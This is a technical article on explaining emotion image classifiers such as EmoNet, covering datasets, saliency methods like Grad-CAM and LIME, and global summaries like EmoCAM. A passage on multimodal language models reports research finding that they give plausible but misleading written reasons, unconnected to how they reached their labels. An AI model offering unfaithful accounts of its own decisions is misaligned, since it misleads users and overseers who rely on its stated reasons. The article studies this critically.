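# Global and Local Explanations of Image Classifiers for Abstract Categories such as Emotion

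## What an emotion classifier does and what there is to explain

An image classifier is a model that takes an image and returns a score for each label in a fixed set. Most image classifiers have labels for objects, such as bicycles or dogs, while an emotion classifier has labels for emotions, such as sadness. Sadness is an abstract category, meaning that the pictures in it share no single object or visible form, which makes the model's decisions harder to explain. A local explanation gives the reasons for one label on one image, while a global explanation describes how the model decides in general.

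An image classifier might label a photograph of an empty playground at dusk "sad". Most viewers could give a reason for that label, such as the absence of children or the fading light, but the classifier may not have relied on either. A model that had only learned to associate dark blue pictures with the word "sad" would give the same label.

### From pixels to scores

The classifier receives the photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, which give the amounts of red, green and blue. A series of layers processes the grid, each computing new numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's numbers. In a convolutional network, long the standard design for this work, the early layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At every position, the network multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. A large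 sum means that the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge between a dark area and a light one. The next layer applies its own filters to these sums, so it responds to combinations of edges, and later layers respond to larger patterns. *MindLink-Eumpy*, which presents a software toolbox for emotion recognition, illustrates this progression in a network for faces, with edges and light appearing in the first two convolutional layers and eyes and mouth in the last.

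AlexNet, an object classifier on which several emotion models build, has eight layers. Five are convolutional. The other three are fully connected, so each unit in them takes a weighted sum of all the activations in the layer before. The last layer produces one raw score per label. AlexNet's has 1,000 of them, one for each object category in its training set, as *Three-stage processing of category and variation information by entangled interactive mechanisms* describes. A function known as softmax then converts the raw scores z₁ to z_K into positive numbers that add up to one:

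p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose the playground classifier has eight emotion labels, and the photograph gets a raw score of 3 for sadness, 1.5 for fear, 1 for contentment and 0 for each of the other five. Softmax turns these scores into about 62 percent for sadness, 14 for fear, 8 for contentment and 3 for each of the rest. The classifier reports the label with the highest percentage. The 62 percent depends on which other labels are in the list, so it does not measure the amount of sadness in the picture. Removing "fear" from the list raises sadness to 72 percent for the same photograph.

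The network's weights are set by training. The network processes an image that people have already labeled, and a loss function measures how far the output is from that label. The usual loss function is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that label. The loss for the playground image is 0.47 if the annotators labeled it sad and 2.47 if they labeled it contentment. The gradient descent algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats over thousands of images. No one specifies which visible properties should count, so the network may come to rely on any regularity that lowers the loss, including an accidental one. This is the main reason people want explanations of the finished model.

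### Three tasks with one name

"Emotion recognition" covers three tasks, and an explanation makes sense only when it is clear which of them the classifier performs.

The oldest task is to name the expression on a face. Given a typical input, such as a close-up of a bride with tears on her cheeks, a facial classifier may well output "sadness". According to *Exploiting facial emotion recognition system for ambient assisted living technologies*, nearly all modern datasets for this task use the same seven labels: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, neutrality, sadness and surprise. Some popular older datasets show actors posing emotions on instruction. In *FindingEmo*, Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues (2024) mention one with 10 actors and another with 123, and call the posed expressions caricatures.

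The second task is to classify the emotion of people in a scene. Mertens and colleagues use the bride as an example of a misleading close-up. The full photograph shows the groom reading from a prepared text and bystanders smiling at the couple, so her tears are plainly tears of joy. A classifier for this task therefore has to use clothing, setting and the other people as well as the face. EMOTIC, an earlier dataset of this type, marks individual people in each photograph and labels each one, while FindingEmo gives a single label to the whole scene.

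The third task is to predict what the viewer will feel. The playground image falls under this task. It contains no faces or people, so the first two tasks don't apply to it, but many viewers would feel something on seeing it.

The first two tasks deal with expressed emotion, which an observer attributes to a person in the image. The third deals with evoked emotion, which the image produces in the viewer. *AICA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text together, makes the same distinction between its datasets. Expressed and evoked emotion can conflict. In *EmoSet*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared the faces in their pictures with the emotions that the pictures evoked, and found that the most common facial expression in pictures that evoked fear was a happy one. They suggest that the smiles are sinister, which is a reasonable guess. An explanation of a "fear"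 label that highlights a smiling mouth therefore looks like an error in a classifier of expressed emotion, but may be sound in a classifier of evoked emotion.

### EmoNet, FindingEmo and EmoSet

Philip Kragel, a neuroscientist then at the University of Colorado Boulder, adapted AlexNet to make EmoNet, a classifier of the emotion that an image evokes. Doulfoukar, Mertens and Vennekens (2024), in *EmoCAM*, describe replacing AlexNet's last layer and training the new one on 137,482 images labelled with the emotion each evokes. If so, the earlier layers still hold the filters that AlexNet learned for telling objects apart. Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, report that the layer just before the output has 4,096 units, so a raw score for "awe" is a weighted sum of 4,096 activations. Anyone with the software can print the whole sum,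 but it explains very little because the activations have no names.

Sources differ on how many labels EmoNet has, but 20 is much better supported than 26. Doulfoukar and colleagues give 26, whereas Jang and Kragel give 20, as does CU Boulder's announcement, *A computer system that knows how you feel* (2019). Kragel, Reddan and colleagues (2019) introduced EmoNet in *Emotion schemas are embedded in the human visual system*, and the data they released with it comprise 20 emotion models of brain activity. In the FindingEmo experiments, Mertens, who also co-wrote *EmoCAM*, fed EmoNet's output into other models as a list of 20 numbers. The figure of 26 may be a confusion with EMOTIC, which has 26 emotion categories.

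It is less clear who supplied EmoNet's labels, because the training images are private. CU Boulder mentions only earlier research into people's typical emotional responses to images. Cowen and Keltner's 2017 collection shows how such research obtains its labels. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) reports that between 9 and 17 observers judged each of the collection's 2,185 short videos, ticking whichever of 34 emotion words described what the clip made them feel, and that the researchers averaged the ticks.

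In a test on 25,000 images, EmoNet recognised 11 of its 20 categories reliably. It exceeded 95 percent on craving and sexual desire and had more trouble with confusion, awe and surprise. (EmoNet has no connection with Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025), in *EmoNet-Face*, who built a benchmark for reading emotion from faces.)

FindingEmo is a dataset of photographs that show several people together in natural settings. It has public labels for 25,869 photographs and a private set of 1,525 more. Mertens and colleagues gathered the pictures with automatic web searches that combined an emotion, a group of people and a setting, such as "amused seniors circus". They recruited 655 annotators through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each annotator chose from the 24 emotions of Plutchik's wheel, which has eight groups of three emotions that differ in intensity, such as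 annoyance, anger and rage. They also rated how positive and how intense the emotion was. Each photograph in the public set has labels from only one annotator, which matters because people often disagree about emotion labels. The groups are also uneven in size, with 7,026 photographs under joy and 888 under surprise.

Mertens and colleagues trained a range of networks to predict the eight groups and found the task hard for all of them. Newer transformer networks, which do not rely on sliding filters, had no real advantage over older convolutional ones. This is one reason convolutional networks are still used for this work. Motiejauskas (2026), for example, builds a visual emotion recognition model on one.

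EmoSet is a much larger dataset and concerns evoked emotion. Yang and colleagues searched four image sites with 810 emotion keywords and kept 3.3 million pictures, each with a provisional label based on the keyword that found it. People then checked a portion, which left 118,102 images with human-approved labels for eight emotions: amusement, awe, contentment, excitement, anger, disgust, fear and sadness. The 60 annotators had first passed an empathy questionnaire and a trial run on 100 pictures from an older dataset. Ten of them saw each image and answered yes or no to a question such as "Do you feel excitement when you see this picture?" An image was kept only if more than seven said yes. The resulting labels are cleaner than FindingEmo's, but the procedure discards pictures about which people disagree. It also assumes that an image evokes one emotion at a time, a simplification that Yang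 and colleagues acknowledge.

EmoSet also records six attributes of its images. Brightness and colourfulness are numbers between 0 and 1. The other four are scene type (365 possible values), object class (600), facial expression (6) and human action (400). Software proposed the values, and the annotators confirmed or rejected them. The playground photograph would have a low brightness, a scene type and a few object classes, but no facial expression or human action. The imaginary classifier for this photograph can use EmoSet's eight labels, with "sad" standing for sadness.

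### Local and global explanations

A local explanation accounts for the score that the model computed for one label on one image. For the playground, the explanation might be that the dark sky and the empty swings contributed most to the score for "sad", and that brightening the sky lowers that score. Many local explanations are saliency maps, which colour each region of the image by how much it contributed.

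A global explanation describes how the model generally classifies images, including how its scores vary from image to image across a whole label or dataset. It might show, for example, that the classifier tends to label crying faces, gravestones and dim, colourless scenes "sad". The explanation always depends on the set of images used. The same classifier could appear to rely on faces when run on wedding photographs and on light when run on landscapes.

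Neither a global nor a local explanation supplies the other. Crying faces may be the strongest cue for "sad" across the dataset, but the playground photograph contains none, so this global explanation doesn't account for its label. The swings may have raised the score for "sad" in this photograph, yet raise the score for "amusement" in sunny pictures where children are on them. A person who saw only the playground's saliency map could easily conclude that the classifier generally associates swings with sadness. Doulfoukar and colleagues note that class activation maps, a common technique for making saliency maps, let a person inspect images one at a time but do not by themselves provide an analysis of a whole collection.

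Explaining a classifier's output is different from explaining why a person feels the emotion, though the two are easily confused. The playground may sadden a viewer because it recalls childhood, but the classifier computes its output only from pixel values and trained weights. CU Boulder reports that EmoNet predicted anxiety for a plain black screen, craving for red, amusement for a picture of puppies, and romance for a picture of two puppies. An explanation of EmoNet therefore has to mention the number of puppies, which a psychologist's theory of romance can leave out.

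EmoSet's attributes can cause the same confusion. Yang and colleagues found that brighter pictures more often had positive labels and that particular scenes went with particular emotions. These findings are about the pictures and the people who labelled them. A network trained on those labels may learn to use brightness or something else that accompanies it, and we can find out which only by examining the network.

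Accuracy is the share of images on which the classifier's label matches the annotators' label. It can be high while the reasons behind the classifier's labels remain unknown. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, reached 74 percent on EmoSet's test images when Yang and colleagues trained it on EmoSet. The same trained network reached 56 percent on FI, an older dataset with the same eight emotions, while a ResNet-50 trained on FI reached 68 percent. So part of what the first network had learned did not carry over. That part cannot be identified from the percentages alone. It could be the colours, the typical scenes, or a difference in how the two groups of annotators applied the words. A label does not have to be correct to have an explanation. If every annotator found the empty playground peaceful, the classifier's "sad" would count as a mistake, but particular features of the photograph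 would still have produced it.

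## Local explanations of a single image

The most common local explanation is a saliency map. This section describes two ways of making one, Grad-CAM and LIME. It applies both to the playground photograph, which the imaginary classifier scored at 62 percent for "sad".

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) starts from the last convolutional layer. This layer's filters respond to fairly complex patterns, and its activations still correspond to positions in the image, information that the fully connected layers after it lose. Each filter produces a feature map, a small grid of activations that covers the whole image. In VGG-16, a convolutional network used in many of the paper's tests, the grid is 14 by 14.

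Let A_k(i, j) be the activation of feature map k in row i and column j, and let y be the raw score for "sad", before softmax. The network processes the photograph once, and the software then computes the gradient of y with respect to every activation. This gradient is the rate at which y would rise if that one activation rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over all Z positions in the grid gives one weight per feature map:

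α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

The value of the saliency map at each position is the weighted sum of the activations there, with negative results set to zero:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j))

Suppose the playground classifier had only three feature maps. The first responds to dark, smooth areas and has a weight of 0.5, the second to thin vertical lines with a weight of 0.2, and the third to bright spots with a weight of −0.4. The activations in a patch of sky are 4, 0 and 1, so the weighted sum is 2 + 0 − 0.4 = 1.6. The activations over the chains of a swing are 1, 3 and 0, which gives 1.1. Those over a lit street lamp are 1, 0 and 5, which gives −1.5, and the map shows zero there because negative sums are set to zero. The software then stretches the small grid to the size of the photograph and colours the sky red and the swings orange, leaving the lamp blank.

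Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because those regions probably belong to other labels. That makes sense for a photograph of a dog and a cat, where someone asking about "dog" has no interest in the cat. It is less suitable for emotions, because someone who wonders why the score for "sad" isn't higher would want to see the lamp that lowers it. A variant of the method reverses the sign of the gradients, which highlights the lamp instead of the sky.

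The weights are also approximate. A gradient describes the effect of a small change, so Grad-CAM treats everything after the last convolutional layer as linear, although in most networks it is not.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the network's internals. It divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. The classifier scores every copy. LIME then fits a simple linear model that predicts the score from which patches are visible, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. It limits the number of patches with a non-zero weight so that people can understand the result. Ribeiro and colleagues used ten patches in their image example.

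For the playground, a patch of sky might get a weight of 0.09, which means that greying it out lowers the probability of "sad" by about nine percentage points. The copies are random, so a second run can give somewhat different weights, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking the uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Greying out can hide an object such as a dog, but it is an awkward way to delete part of a sad picture because the grey itself may make the picture gloomier, for example when it covers a sunset.

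### Altered images, similar images and written reasons

A counterfactual image is a copy of the picture, changed as little as possible, that the classifier labels differently. For the playground, one could brighten the sky in small steps until "contentment" overtakes "sad". If a slight brightening is enough, while adding children to the swings changes nothing, the label depended on the light. Counterfactuals can explain labels that depend on a property of the whole picture. However, one edit may change several things, since brightening a sky also shifts its colours. An unrealistic edit may also produce an image unlike anything in the training set, and the classifier's response to it may tell us little about how it labels ordinary photographs.

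An interface can also explain a prediction by showing similar pictures with people's ratings of them. Yonekura, Kohda and colleagues (2026), in *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision–Language Representations of Built Environments*, did this with EMOIS, a dataset of 1,544 photographs of indoor and outdoor spaces without people. About 120 Japanese adults rated each picture for valence (how pleasant it is), and about 120 others rated it for arousal (how stirring it is). CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, converts each picture into 512 numbers, from which a linear model predicts the two ratings. The interface displays the prediction beside the three EMOIS pictures with the most similar numbers. For a traditional Japanese room, it retrieved similar rooms, all with low arousal and valence above 5 on a seven-point scale. The pictures retrieved for a factory-like space were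 less similar and their ratings varied more, so a user has reason to trust that prediction less.

Yonekura and colleagues state that the interface is not meant to explain why the model made a prediction, and they have not yet tested it with users. Their caution is justified, because the search for similar pictures weights all 512 numbers equally, whereas the linear model gives each its own weight. Two pictures can therefore count as similar because of features that hardly affect the prediction. A user shown three other deserted playgrounds with low ratings would learn how people feel about such places, but not whether the model relied on the dusk or the empty swings.

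Multimodal language models, which take both images and text, can label the playground and add a written reason, such as "the empty swings and fading light suggest loneliness". Words can express mood, absence and relations between people, which have no obvious place on a saliency map. However, the model generates the reason as it generates any other text, and the features mentioned in it may not have influenced the label.

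In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested four such models on objects, pets, flowers and textures. Each model received one or five labelled examples per category and then classified a new picture, either with no explanation or with one of four kinds, ranging from ordinary sentences to formal logic. Average accuracy fell from 93.8 percent with no explanation to 90.1 percent with formal logic. Most of that drop came from one model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which fell from 95.1 to 83.0 percent. Ordinary sentences barely lowered accuracy, so the claim in the title holds mainly for formal explanations. Textures, the least object-like of the categories, were the hardest to classify under every condition.

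A correct label could also come with a false reason. In one case, a model named the right flower species but gave the wrong number of petals. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues had another language model grade the reasons against the picture, which measures whether a reason is true of the picture, not whether it influenced the label. They cite earlier work on language models to address influence. According to their summary, Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models often produce plausible but misleading reasons, Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that models frequently answer without using their own written reasoning, and Barez and colleagues (2025) argue that such reasoning does not reliably reflect the internal computation. This work gives good reason to distrust the sentence about the swings, but doesn't prove it wrong. Erasing the swings from the photograph and checking whether the label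 changes would test it directly.

### What a saliency map leaves out

A saliency map has one number for each location. In Grad-CAM, that number is a sum over all the feature maps, so it does not show which of them contributed. If the playground's map marks the sky in red, the filters responsible could be responding to darkness, to the colour blue or to large empty areas. The map would look the same in each case, so it shows where the evidence is without showing which of these features the classifier used.

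This matters little when the label is "dog" and the red area covers a dog, but it matters more for emotions. *Stimuli-Aware Visual Emotion Analysis* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier of evoked emotion with separate branches for the whole image, the objects in it and the largest face. For the whole-image branch, the researchers made class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM. The map for an amusement picture highlights the warm lights of a carousel. They conclude that this branch relies mainly on colour, but the lights are also bright and attached to a carousel, so the map can't show which of these features mattered. When they removed the colour from the pictures and kept only the brightness, the branch's accuracy fell from 67.93 to 64.16 percent, which suggests that colour helped but that most of the accuracy didn't depend on it.

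Lighting and mood are also hard to show on a map because they belong to the whole picture. If the classifier responds to dusk, an accurate map of the playground might be red everywhere, which a viewer could easily mistake for a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues concede this limitation for LIME, giving the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which the presence or absence of individual patches cannot explain. A map also cannot highlight the missing children, because they occupy no pixels.

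Relations are equally hard to mark. Yang, Li and colleagues point out that white roses beside a bride are likely to evoke awe, while a white rose beside a tombstone may evoke sadness. A map can colour both the rose and the tombstone, but it can't show that one changes the effect of the other. LIME's linear model can't express this either, because it gives each patch a fixed weight and adds the weights up, so the rose would contribute the same amount with or without the tombstone. The same applies to FindingEmo's tearful bride and the smiling people around her. The object branch of Yang, Li and colleagues' network is designed to combine objects, but its visualisation only shows boxes shaded by importance, not how the objects combine.

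One failure case from Yang, Li and colleagues shows how little a map may help with errors. The network predicted excitement for a picture of a boy dressed as a clown, with colourful clothes and an exaggerated painted smile. Yang, Li and colleagues see sadness in the boy's eyes and add that people know clowns often only pretend to be happy. A map that highlighted the boy's face would look reasonable for either label, because the smile suits "excitement" and the eyes suit "sad".

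### From a sensible map to a sensible model

People often judge a classifier by whether its saliency maps look right. Khaireddin and Chen (2021), in *Facial Emotion Recognition*, trained a network that reached 73.28 percent accuracy on FER2013, a dataset of faces with seven emotion labels. They made one saliency map per emotion. They noted with approval that one map almost perfectly covered a woman's face, and they called highlighted background pixels "clear mistakes". They concluded from the maps that the network captures most of the critical regions for each emotion.

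This kind of argument has three premises:

- The map shows the regions on which the score depended.
- Those regions are the ones that should matter.
- A classifier that uses the right regions uses them for the right reasons.

If all three are true, the classifier decided sensibly on that image.

The premise about the map is that it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on networks that classify objects, digits and clothing. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and made a new map of the same image after each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change. Grad-CAM's maps changed, and so did maps of the plain gradient for each pixel. Guided Backpropagation, which also traces gradients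 back to the pixels but discards negative values along the way, produced almost the same map throughout. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's to get finer detail, also failed this test.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorise shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Adebayo and colleagues also found that a simple edge detector, which uses no trained network, gave results very similar to some saliency maps. A saliency map that clearly outlines a bird is therefore poor evidence of how the network recognised the bird.

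Two papers partly answer this criticism. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the randomisation test depends on the images and the task. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, even a random network may produce a map of that object. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the correct object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. This is a fair objection to the original test, but it is hard to extend to sadness, where often no single object determines the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that, among the methods it tested, those that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to randomisation. The problem would then lie with particular methods rather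 than with saliency maps in general.

Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong regions. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) goes too far when it applies the test to a newer type of network and takes the result to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Selvaraju and colleagues checked Grad-CAM more directly by covering patches of 2,510 photographs and recording how the score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and Grad-CAM's maps was 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is low, though higher than Guided Backpropagation's 0.168. Guided Grad-CAM had the highest correlation, 0.261, despite failing Adebayo and colleagues' test.

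A map may correctly locate the evidence for a label and still have little to do with the network's final decision. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat too slightly for people to notice, and the network then gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99 percent. Grad-CAM's maps for "dog" and "cat" still highlighted the right animals, although the network gave both labels a probability of almost zero. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as a strength of the method, but it also means that a sensible map for "sad" doesn't show that the network classified the picture as sad.

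The viewer judges whether the highlighted regions are the ones that should matter, and usually has an opinion beforehand. This leaves room for confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's expectations and to question evidence that doesn't. Khaireddin and Chen's reading is open to this objection because they counted the face as a success and the background as a mistake, although the same procedure highlighted both and the network may have used both. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, by Müller, Thoß and colleagues, lists three possible reasons for a mismatch between a map and human attention: the network used unsuitable regions, the map is inaccurate, or people are wrong about which regions matter. A match deserves the same scrutiny, since an inaccurate map can highlight a face by accident. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake maps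 from a network trained on shuffled labels for legitimate ones. This risk is plausible, but their experiments did not measure it, because they compared maps and did not test viewers.

Defenders can answer that maps have exposed bad reasons in practice. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. It did well on similar pictures but reached only 82 percent accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM's maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender. A check of the training pictures confirmed this, as 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90 percent.

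The maps were useful here because a face is a suspicious basis for deciding someone's profession. But people expect an emotion classifier to use the face. If such a classifier had learned to label women "sad" more often than men, its maps could highlight the face just as much as the maps of a classifier that relies on expressions. A saliency map is therefore least able to support the premise that the classifier uses the right reasons.

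Even a sound explanation covers only one image, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest inspecting explanations of several representative images before deciding whether to trust a model.

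## Global explanations built by adding up many images

One way to build a global explanation is to make a local explanation for every image in a dataset and count what recurs. Doing this by eye would take far too long for a dataset as large as FindingEmo. Doulfoukar and colleagues automated this with EmoCAM, which names the regions each local explanation highlights so that software can count them. They used it to explain EmoNet, with FindingEmo's photographs as input.

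### How EmoCAM works

An object detector, YOLOv3, first draws a box around each object in the photograph and names it. Its 601 names come from the Open Images dataset and include "human face", "mouth", "car" and "tree". Doulfoukar and colleagues considered the 20 and 80 names in two other popular detection datasets too few. EmoNet then classifies the same photograph, and Grad-CAM makes a saliency map. The software lays the boxes over the map and computes the mean activation inside each one. A box counts as important if its mean is above 0.3, a threshold the researchers chose by inspecting a small set of images.

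Suppose EmoNet labels a photograph of a football match "excitement", and the map has a mean of 0.6 in the box around a player's face, 0.4 around the ball and 0.1 around a tree. EmoCAM records the face and the ball as important and drops the tree. After processing the whole dataset, it produces a table with a row for each object class and a column for each emotion. Each entry is the percentage of images with that predicted emotion that contain at least one important object of that class. If EmoNet labelled 1,000 photographs "excitement" and 120 of them had an important ball, the entry for ball and excitement would be 12 percent. The columns use EmoNet's labels even where FindingEmo's annotators disagreed, which is appropriate because the table explains the model.

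Human features dominated the table. Apart from clothing, the human face was the most important class for every emotion. Some objects were linked to particular emotions, such as sports equipment to "excitement" and food to "craving". Doulfoukar and colleagues found these two links logical, but were less sure about those between furniture and "interest" and between plants and "surprise". They suspect such links are accidental and come from biases in EmoNet's training images, in FindingEmo, or in both.

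They then repeated the analysis with LIME and three other methods in place of Grad-CAM. Rank correlations among the five tables were consistently high. The most notable difference was that two of the methods linked pillows to "sexual desire". Doulfoukar and colleagues conclude that the choice of method makes little difference, but all five tables come from the same boxes on the same photographs. An object that appears in most photographs will get a high count from almost any map, and one that never appears will always get zero. The tables would therefore probably correlate quite well even if the maps differed a good deal.

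### The pasted rugby ball

EmoCAM's table shows only association. Photographs with sports equipment also tend to contain crowds, floodlights and raised arms, and EmoNet may be responding to those rather than to a ball that happens to lie in the highlighted area. FindingEmo's web searches, which combined an emotion with a setting, may have made such pairings more common. Testing whether the ball itself affects the label requires adding or removing a ball while leaving the rest of the picture unchanged.

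Doulfoukar and colleagues did this with a photograph of two people that EmoNet had labelled "joy". They pasted a rugby ball over one person's head, and the label changed to "excitement". They also tried other positions:

| Position of the rugby ball | "Joy" (%) | "Excitement" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No ball | 92.9 | 1.8 |
| Over the first person's head | 30.2 | 66.1 |
| Immediately left of that position | 34.2 | 62.1 |
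| Immediately right of the first person's face | 43.9 | 42.1 |
| Over the second person's head | 52.0 | 30.7 |

Since nothing else in the photograph changed, the pasted ball must have caused the change in EmoNet's output. It is less clear how, because a ball over someone's head adds sports equipment and also hides a face, and either could lower the score for "joy". Covering the second person's head had a much smaller effect than covering the first person's, so the result also depends on what the ball hides or what surrounds it.

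A larger experiment helps to separate these explanations. The researchers pasted a rugby ball, a football or a lotus flower into every photograph in the dataset at a fixed set of positions, with the object scaled to a fifth of the image's height. The flower changed far fewer labels than the balls did, and "excitement" was not the most common new label for the flower at any position. This suggests that hiding part of the picture isn't enough to produce the effect. The flower is only a partial control, though, because it also differs from a ball in colour and outline. EmoNet may be responding to any smooth, rounded shape, including a melon.

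The larger experiment also shows that the first photograph was not typical. "Excitement" was the most common new label at only 4 of the 17 positions for the rugby ball and 7 for the football. At the other positions, the labels most often changed to "joy" or "admiration". Sports equipment can push EmoNet towards "excitement", as the table suggests, but the label often changes to another emotion instead.

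### Does EmoNet rely on faces?

Doulfoukar and colleagues conclude that EmoNet focuses strongly on human elements, especially the face. They find this encouraging because it matches what psychologists know about how people recognise emotion. The table supports this conclusion less strongly than its high percentages suggest.

Every photograph in FindingEmo shows several people, so almost every photograph contains faces and clothing that the detector can find. The table does not correct for this. Suppose 1,000 photographs have the label "excitement". A face appears in 950 of them and is important in 475, while a ball appears in 50 and is important in 45. The table would show 47.5 percent for faces and 4.5 percent for balls, even though the ball was important in 90 percent of the photographs that had one, and the face in only half. Dividing by the number of photographs that contain each object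 would correct the comparison. EmoNet doesn't need a face to produce a label, since it labelled even a black screen.

Even a corrected percentage might not explain much. If faces are important for every label, their presence doesn't explain why EmoNet chose "joy" over "fear" for a given photograph. The facial expression might explain it, but the object class "human face" includes both smiling and crying faces.

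The table also has no row for anything that the detector cannot name. Dusk, emptiness and colour can't appear in it, however much they affect the score. If EmoNet labelled the playground photograph "sadness" because of the fading light, EmoCAM might credit a tree that stands against the sky, or record nothing at all. (TCAV, a method that tests for concepts defined by example pictures, does not have this restriction.)

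Finally, the mean activation favours small boxes. Doulfoukar and colleagues show a portrait in which the ear gets the highest score, although it is clearly not the most important part. The ear's box is small enough to fit entirely inside a highlighted area, whereas a larger box also includes less activated areas, which lower its mean.

The same group tried to fix this in a later version, EmoCAM++, which Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Popular CNNs to the Brain for Valence Appraisal*, describe. It uses a newer detector and gives each box b the score

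S(b) = max(b) / (1 + max(b) − avg(b))

where max(b) is the highest activation in the box and avg(b) is the mean. Suppose a box around a head has a maximum of 1 and a mean of 0.6, while the smaller box around the ear has a maximum of 0.7 and a mean of 0.65. The ear has the higher mean, but the new scores are 0.71 for the head and 0.67 for the ear, so the head comes out ahead. If the brightest point of the map is on the ear itself, the ear's maximum rises to 1 and its score to 0.74, and the error returns. The new score therefore reduces the problem without removing it.

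Mertens and colleagues regard the boxes as the biggest drawback of their approach. A box around a building usually also contains the people in front of it. In FindingEmo, when a person and an object from the "places" group appeared together, on average 90 percent of the person's box lay inside the object's box. A highlighted face can therefore raise the score of the building behind it. Outlining each object exactly would help, but the most popular models that do so recognise fewer kinds of object. The long list of classes is also less useful than its length suggests, because the newer detector found only 250 of the 601 in FindingEmo.

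The 2025 paper also tested more directly whether networks of this kind depend on people or on their surroundings. The test used 48 photographs of social scenes. In half, the people and the setting were both pleasant or both unpleasant, as with happy guests at a wedding. In the other half they conflicted, as with children playing in a war zone. Fifty people rated each photograph for the valence of the people, of the setting and of the whole image. The researchers then trained only the last layer of a range of convolutional networks, including AlexNet, to predict valence from FindingEmo's photographs.

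When people and setting agreed in valence, the networks' predictions correlated well with the ratings. When they conflicted, the predictions tended to follow the valence of the setting and run against that of the people. A conference presentation of this finding by the same group, Yargholi, Mertens and colleagues (2025), is titled *Valence of the scene context, not the people in the scene*. The test is limited because only 24 photographs had a conflict, the networks predicted valence rather than separate emotions, and none of the networks was EmoNet. But EmoNet is also an AlexNet with a new last layer, so the finding is a good reason to doubt that faces determine its labels. The study also counted clothing as part of the setting, and by that definition the high percentages for clothing in EmoCAM's table would not be evidence of a focus on people.

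### An average that describes no image

A summary can mislead even if the maps are faithful and the detector makes no mistakes. Imagine a classifier that labels 100 photographs "sad". In 50 of them, a crying face accounts for 90 percent of the importance on the saliency map, and various details account for the rest. The other 50 show dark, empty places without people, and there the dark scene accounts for 90 percent. The averages over all 100 photographs are as follows:

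- crying face: (50 × 90 + 50 × 0) / 100 = 45 percent
- dark, empty scene: (50 × 0 + 50 × 90) / 100 = 45 percent
- other details: 10 percent

The importance of the crying face is either 90% or 0% in each photograph, so the average is always off by 45 percentage points. A second classifier that gave equal importance to a crying face and a dark background in every photograph would have the same averages, although it makes its decisions quite differently.

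Someone who reads the averages could reasonably conclude that "sad" requires both a crying face and a dark scene. That person would expect the classifier to give a different label to a child crying in sunlight and to the empty playground, and would be wrong about all 100 photographs.

EmoCAM's table contains counts instead of averages, but it has a similar problem. If "human face" and "tree" each have an entry of 50 percent, the table doesn't show whether they are important in the same 50 photographs or in different halves of the set. It would also hide most of the second group in this example, because "dark, empty scene" is not an object class.

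### Clusters and rules

A simple remedy is to sort the images into groups before summarising them. *Towards Linking Local and Global Explanations for AI Assessments* (Haedecke, Akila and von Rueden, 2024) proposes a method of this kind, which clusters the data and uses local explanations to take the model's predictions into account. Each cluster is meant to reveal one of the model's strategies in terms people can understand. For the 100 sad photographs, two clusters would be enough, one with 90 percent for the crying face and the other with 90 percent for the dark scene. In real data, the groups are rarely so distinct. Someone has to choose how many clusters to use, and too few would bring the averaging problem back.

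Rules can also keep the alternatives apart, because a rule can contain the word "or". The imaginary classifier would have the rule "crying face, or dark sky and empty ground". *Beyond Local Explanations* (Vasu, Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025), from Oregon State University, presents a method that finds such rules automatically. The method first searches each image for small sets of regions that are sufficient for the label. It blurs everything outside a chosen set and checks whether the classifier still gives at least 95 percent of its original score. If it does, and no region can be dropped without losing that score, the set is a minimal sufficient explanation. One image can have several. For example, the classifier might recognise a bird from its head and wing, and equally from its tail.

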